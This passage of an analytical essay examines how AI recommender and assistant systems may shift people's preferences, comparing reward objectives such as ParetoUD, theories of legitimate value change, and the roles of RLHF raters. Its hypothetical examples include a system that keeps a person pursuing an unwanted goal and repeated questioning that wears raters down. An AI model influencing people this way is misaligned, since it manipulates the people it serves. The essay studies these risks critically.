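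Initial reward does not reliably prevent influence either. In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that follows his initial preferences urges him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though he rates every step at −10.

### Five other objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five more:

| Objective | What the system aims for | Main weakness |
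|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts reward | Reward according to the preferences the person would have developed without the system | It can't help her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only plans that leave her preferences on their natural course | Often little remains except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The reward from the present step alone | The system is less capable and may still choose harmful influence |
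| Privileged reward | Reward according to one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | A plan that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Clickbait illustrates the weakness of myopic reward. It pleases people immediately but makes them lose trust in the recommendations, which a system that optimizes only one step ahead does not take into account.

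ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. The letters UD stand for "unambiguously desirable", which means that a plan $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $\theta$. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version welcomes. In Bob's case the sceptic objects to any conspiracy theory, so the system does nothing. The more a person's possible selves disagree, the more often this will happen.

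Doing nothing also has drawbacks. If the household assistant never reads messages because one possible version of a parent would object, the family keeps missing appointments. It may also be unclear what counts as doing nothing, for example whether the assistant may still ask parents to enter changes by hand. Carroll and colleagues accept that a cautious system gives up potential benefits, and that a less cautious one requires someone to judge which influence is acceptable.

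We can't make that judgment from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same scores can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. Suppose a boy gives his first swimming lesson −100 and every later one +100. Formally he is in Bob's position, but few parents would want the instructor to do nothing. The two cases differ in how the change comes about and what it does to the person, and the model leaves both out.

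### Which changes are legitimate?

Two raters' support for message-reading could each shift by 20 points in a week for different reasons. The first favours it until she reads a good argument that grandparents and school friends never agreed to let a machine read what they write. The second opposes it but eventually gives in after being asked the question in 40 different wordings. A month later, each still holds her new view and considers it her own. Most people would trust the first change and distrust the second, and a theory of legitimate change should explain why.

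In *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts, and *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how the change came about. Someone might come to love jazz by choosing to go to concerts or through a cult's coercive persuasion. The love of jazz is the same, but the second process is objectionable. Ammann tentatively judges legitimacy by how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it.

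This criterion works fairly well for the two raters. The first could examine the argument and reject it, while the second could not stop the question from coming back. But the second rater chose the job and could have quit, and the first never asked to hear the argument. Raters can have more or less control, so a company would have to decide how much is enough. It could give them more by letting them permanently skip a question and see how often they have already answered it.

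Another theory holds that a change in preferences is legitimate if the earlier self would endorse it. If endorsing the change means approving of the result, the theory rejects both changes, because each rater ended up with a view she had opposed. It then has the same problem as initial reward, since no argument could legitimately change anyone's mind. The theory does better if the earlier self judges the process, because most people are willing to be persuaded by a good argument but not to be worn down by repetition. This version also suits unfamiliar questions, where a rater may have no earlier view of the result but can still say how she wants to form one.

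The later self is a poor judge in these cases, because both raters approve of their new views. A company could improve the test by telling each rater how her view had changed. The second rater might withdraw her answer on learning that she had refused 39 times. However, if the questions have changed her enough, she may decide that her earlier refusals were mistakes.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider it neither possible nor desirable to stop AI systems from influencing preferences. They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often, and propose that a system should improve people's wellbeing within five limits:

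- **Inner coherence.** It shouldn't create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person she becomes should not reject what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
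- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement gives the same answer as the later self and passes both raters. Epistemic integrity probably passes both too, since nobody told the second rater anything false. Inner coherence is more useful, because her vote for message-reading conflicts with her values if she still says that privacy is among the deepest of them. But enough questions might also weaken that value and so remove the conflict.

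Bounded influence is stricter on the wrong rater. Kanwal and Tran measure how far a person's expected preferences are from the baseline at each step, and limit both the largest distance and the sum over all steps. Suppose the first rater moves 20 points at the first of 40 steps and stays there, while the second moves half a point at every step. Both reach a distance of 20, but the sums are

$$40 \times 20 = 800 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 410.$$

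Any limit that stopped the second change would therefore also stop the first. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap on distance as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula doesn't measure speed. An actual speed limit wouldn't work any better, because the argument changed preferences all at once, while the repetition changed them slowly.

A different baseline could fix this. If the company compares each rater with someone who has heard every relevant consideration once, the first rater is close to the baseline and the second is 20 points away. But whoever picks this baseline has already decided that hearing an argument is a legitimate influence and hearing a question 40 times is not. Kanwal and Tran say their framework leaves the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance for others to choose. They suggest, for example, that an educational system's baseline could be a human tutor.

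Judging the process seems the best starting point of these four, because it can distinguish between the two raters without requiring us to decide first whether assistants should read messages. It still requires a record of what each rater saw, how often she saw it and whether she could refuse.

### What the raters are there to do

Whether a shift spoils an answer also depends on why the company asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, they apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under *evidence*, they provide information about something independent of the designers, such as a fact or a community's preferences. Under *authority*, they decide how the system should behave, as a randomly chosen, representative "mini-legislature".

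Each role implies a different kind of contamination:

| Role | What contaminates an answer | Rater persuaded by an argument | Rater worn down by questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Moving away from the designers' judgment | Only if the designers reject the argument | Only if the designers oppose message-reading |
| Evidence about a fact | Becoming less accurate | No, if the argument makes her more accurate | Yes, if she becomes less accurate |
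| Evidence about a community's preferences | No longer resembling the community | Yes, if the community hasn't heard the argument | Yes |
| Authority | Losing the independence to decide | No | Yes |

Once a good argument has persuaded the rater, her answer is a less reliable guide to what most parents think, because most parents haven't heard the argument. But if the company wants her to decide on behalf of other parents, the same argument makes her better at the job.

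The roles also determine which corrections are acceptable. Under extension, designers may overrule raters. OpenAI's developers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early RLHF system. They wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they selected raters based on agreement with their own judgments. Subtracting an average shift makes sense when raters are evidence about a community, since the aim is to estimate what people outside the study think. But if raters have authority, changing their votes afterwards means overruling them, so a company that had worn them down would have to ask a new group.

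Giving less weight to raters who disagree with the rest is similarly risky. Coyne considers it reasonable to treat disagreement as noise when there is one right answer, or when raters stand in for the designers. When raters represent a community, their disagreement is part of what the company wants to know, and removing it can erase a minority's views.

Coyne recommends splitting a task into parts and choosing the raters' role in each. Where the assistant sends messages is a question of fact, while what customers would accept depends on a community's preferences. Raters may need the authority to decide the default for homes with teenagers, because reasonable people disagree about it and it affects teenagers who never bought the assistant. Raters should know which role they have. Coyne criticises instructions that only ask whether an output is helpful or harmless, because a rater can't tell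 whether to give her own view, the company's or the public's.

### Corrections that remove inconvenient answers

Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values that a correction tries to recover correspond to anything real, and whether the correction might remove valuable information. They also ask whether a company could abuse such corrections to discard feedback it finds inconvenient.

A company could favor the result it wants, without falsifying anything, by choosing which shifts to correct. Suppose 46% of parents support message-reading after a query that mentions both the teenager's privacy and missed lessons. The company's experiments show that mentioning privacy lowers support by 6 points, that mentioning missed lessons raises it by 7, and that the two effects add up. Correcting for privacy alone gives 52% support, correcting for missed lessons alone gives 39%, and correcting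 for both gives 45%. A company that wants to launch the feature could report the 52%, say it had removed a known bias, and describe the result as what parents want.

Coyne warns of a related problem, in which a company keeps most of the control over a decision but claims that independent raters made it. The raters then appear partly responsible for any harm. A correction that the company chooses after seeing the votes could have the same effect.

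The company can make this harder by choosing its corrections before it sees the answers and applying them whichever way they move the result. It should also publish the uncorrected figures and the wording of the query. Someone with no stake in the launch should decide which influences count as bias, because the experiments can measure the 6 points and the 7 points but can't show whether either mention misled anyone.
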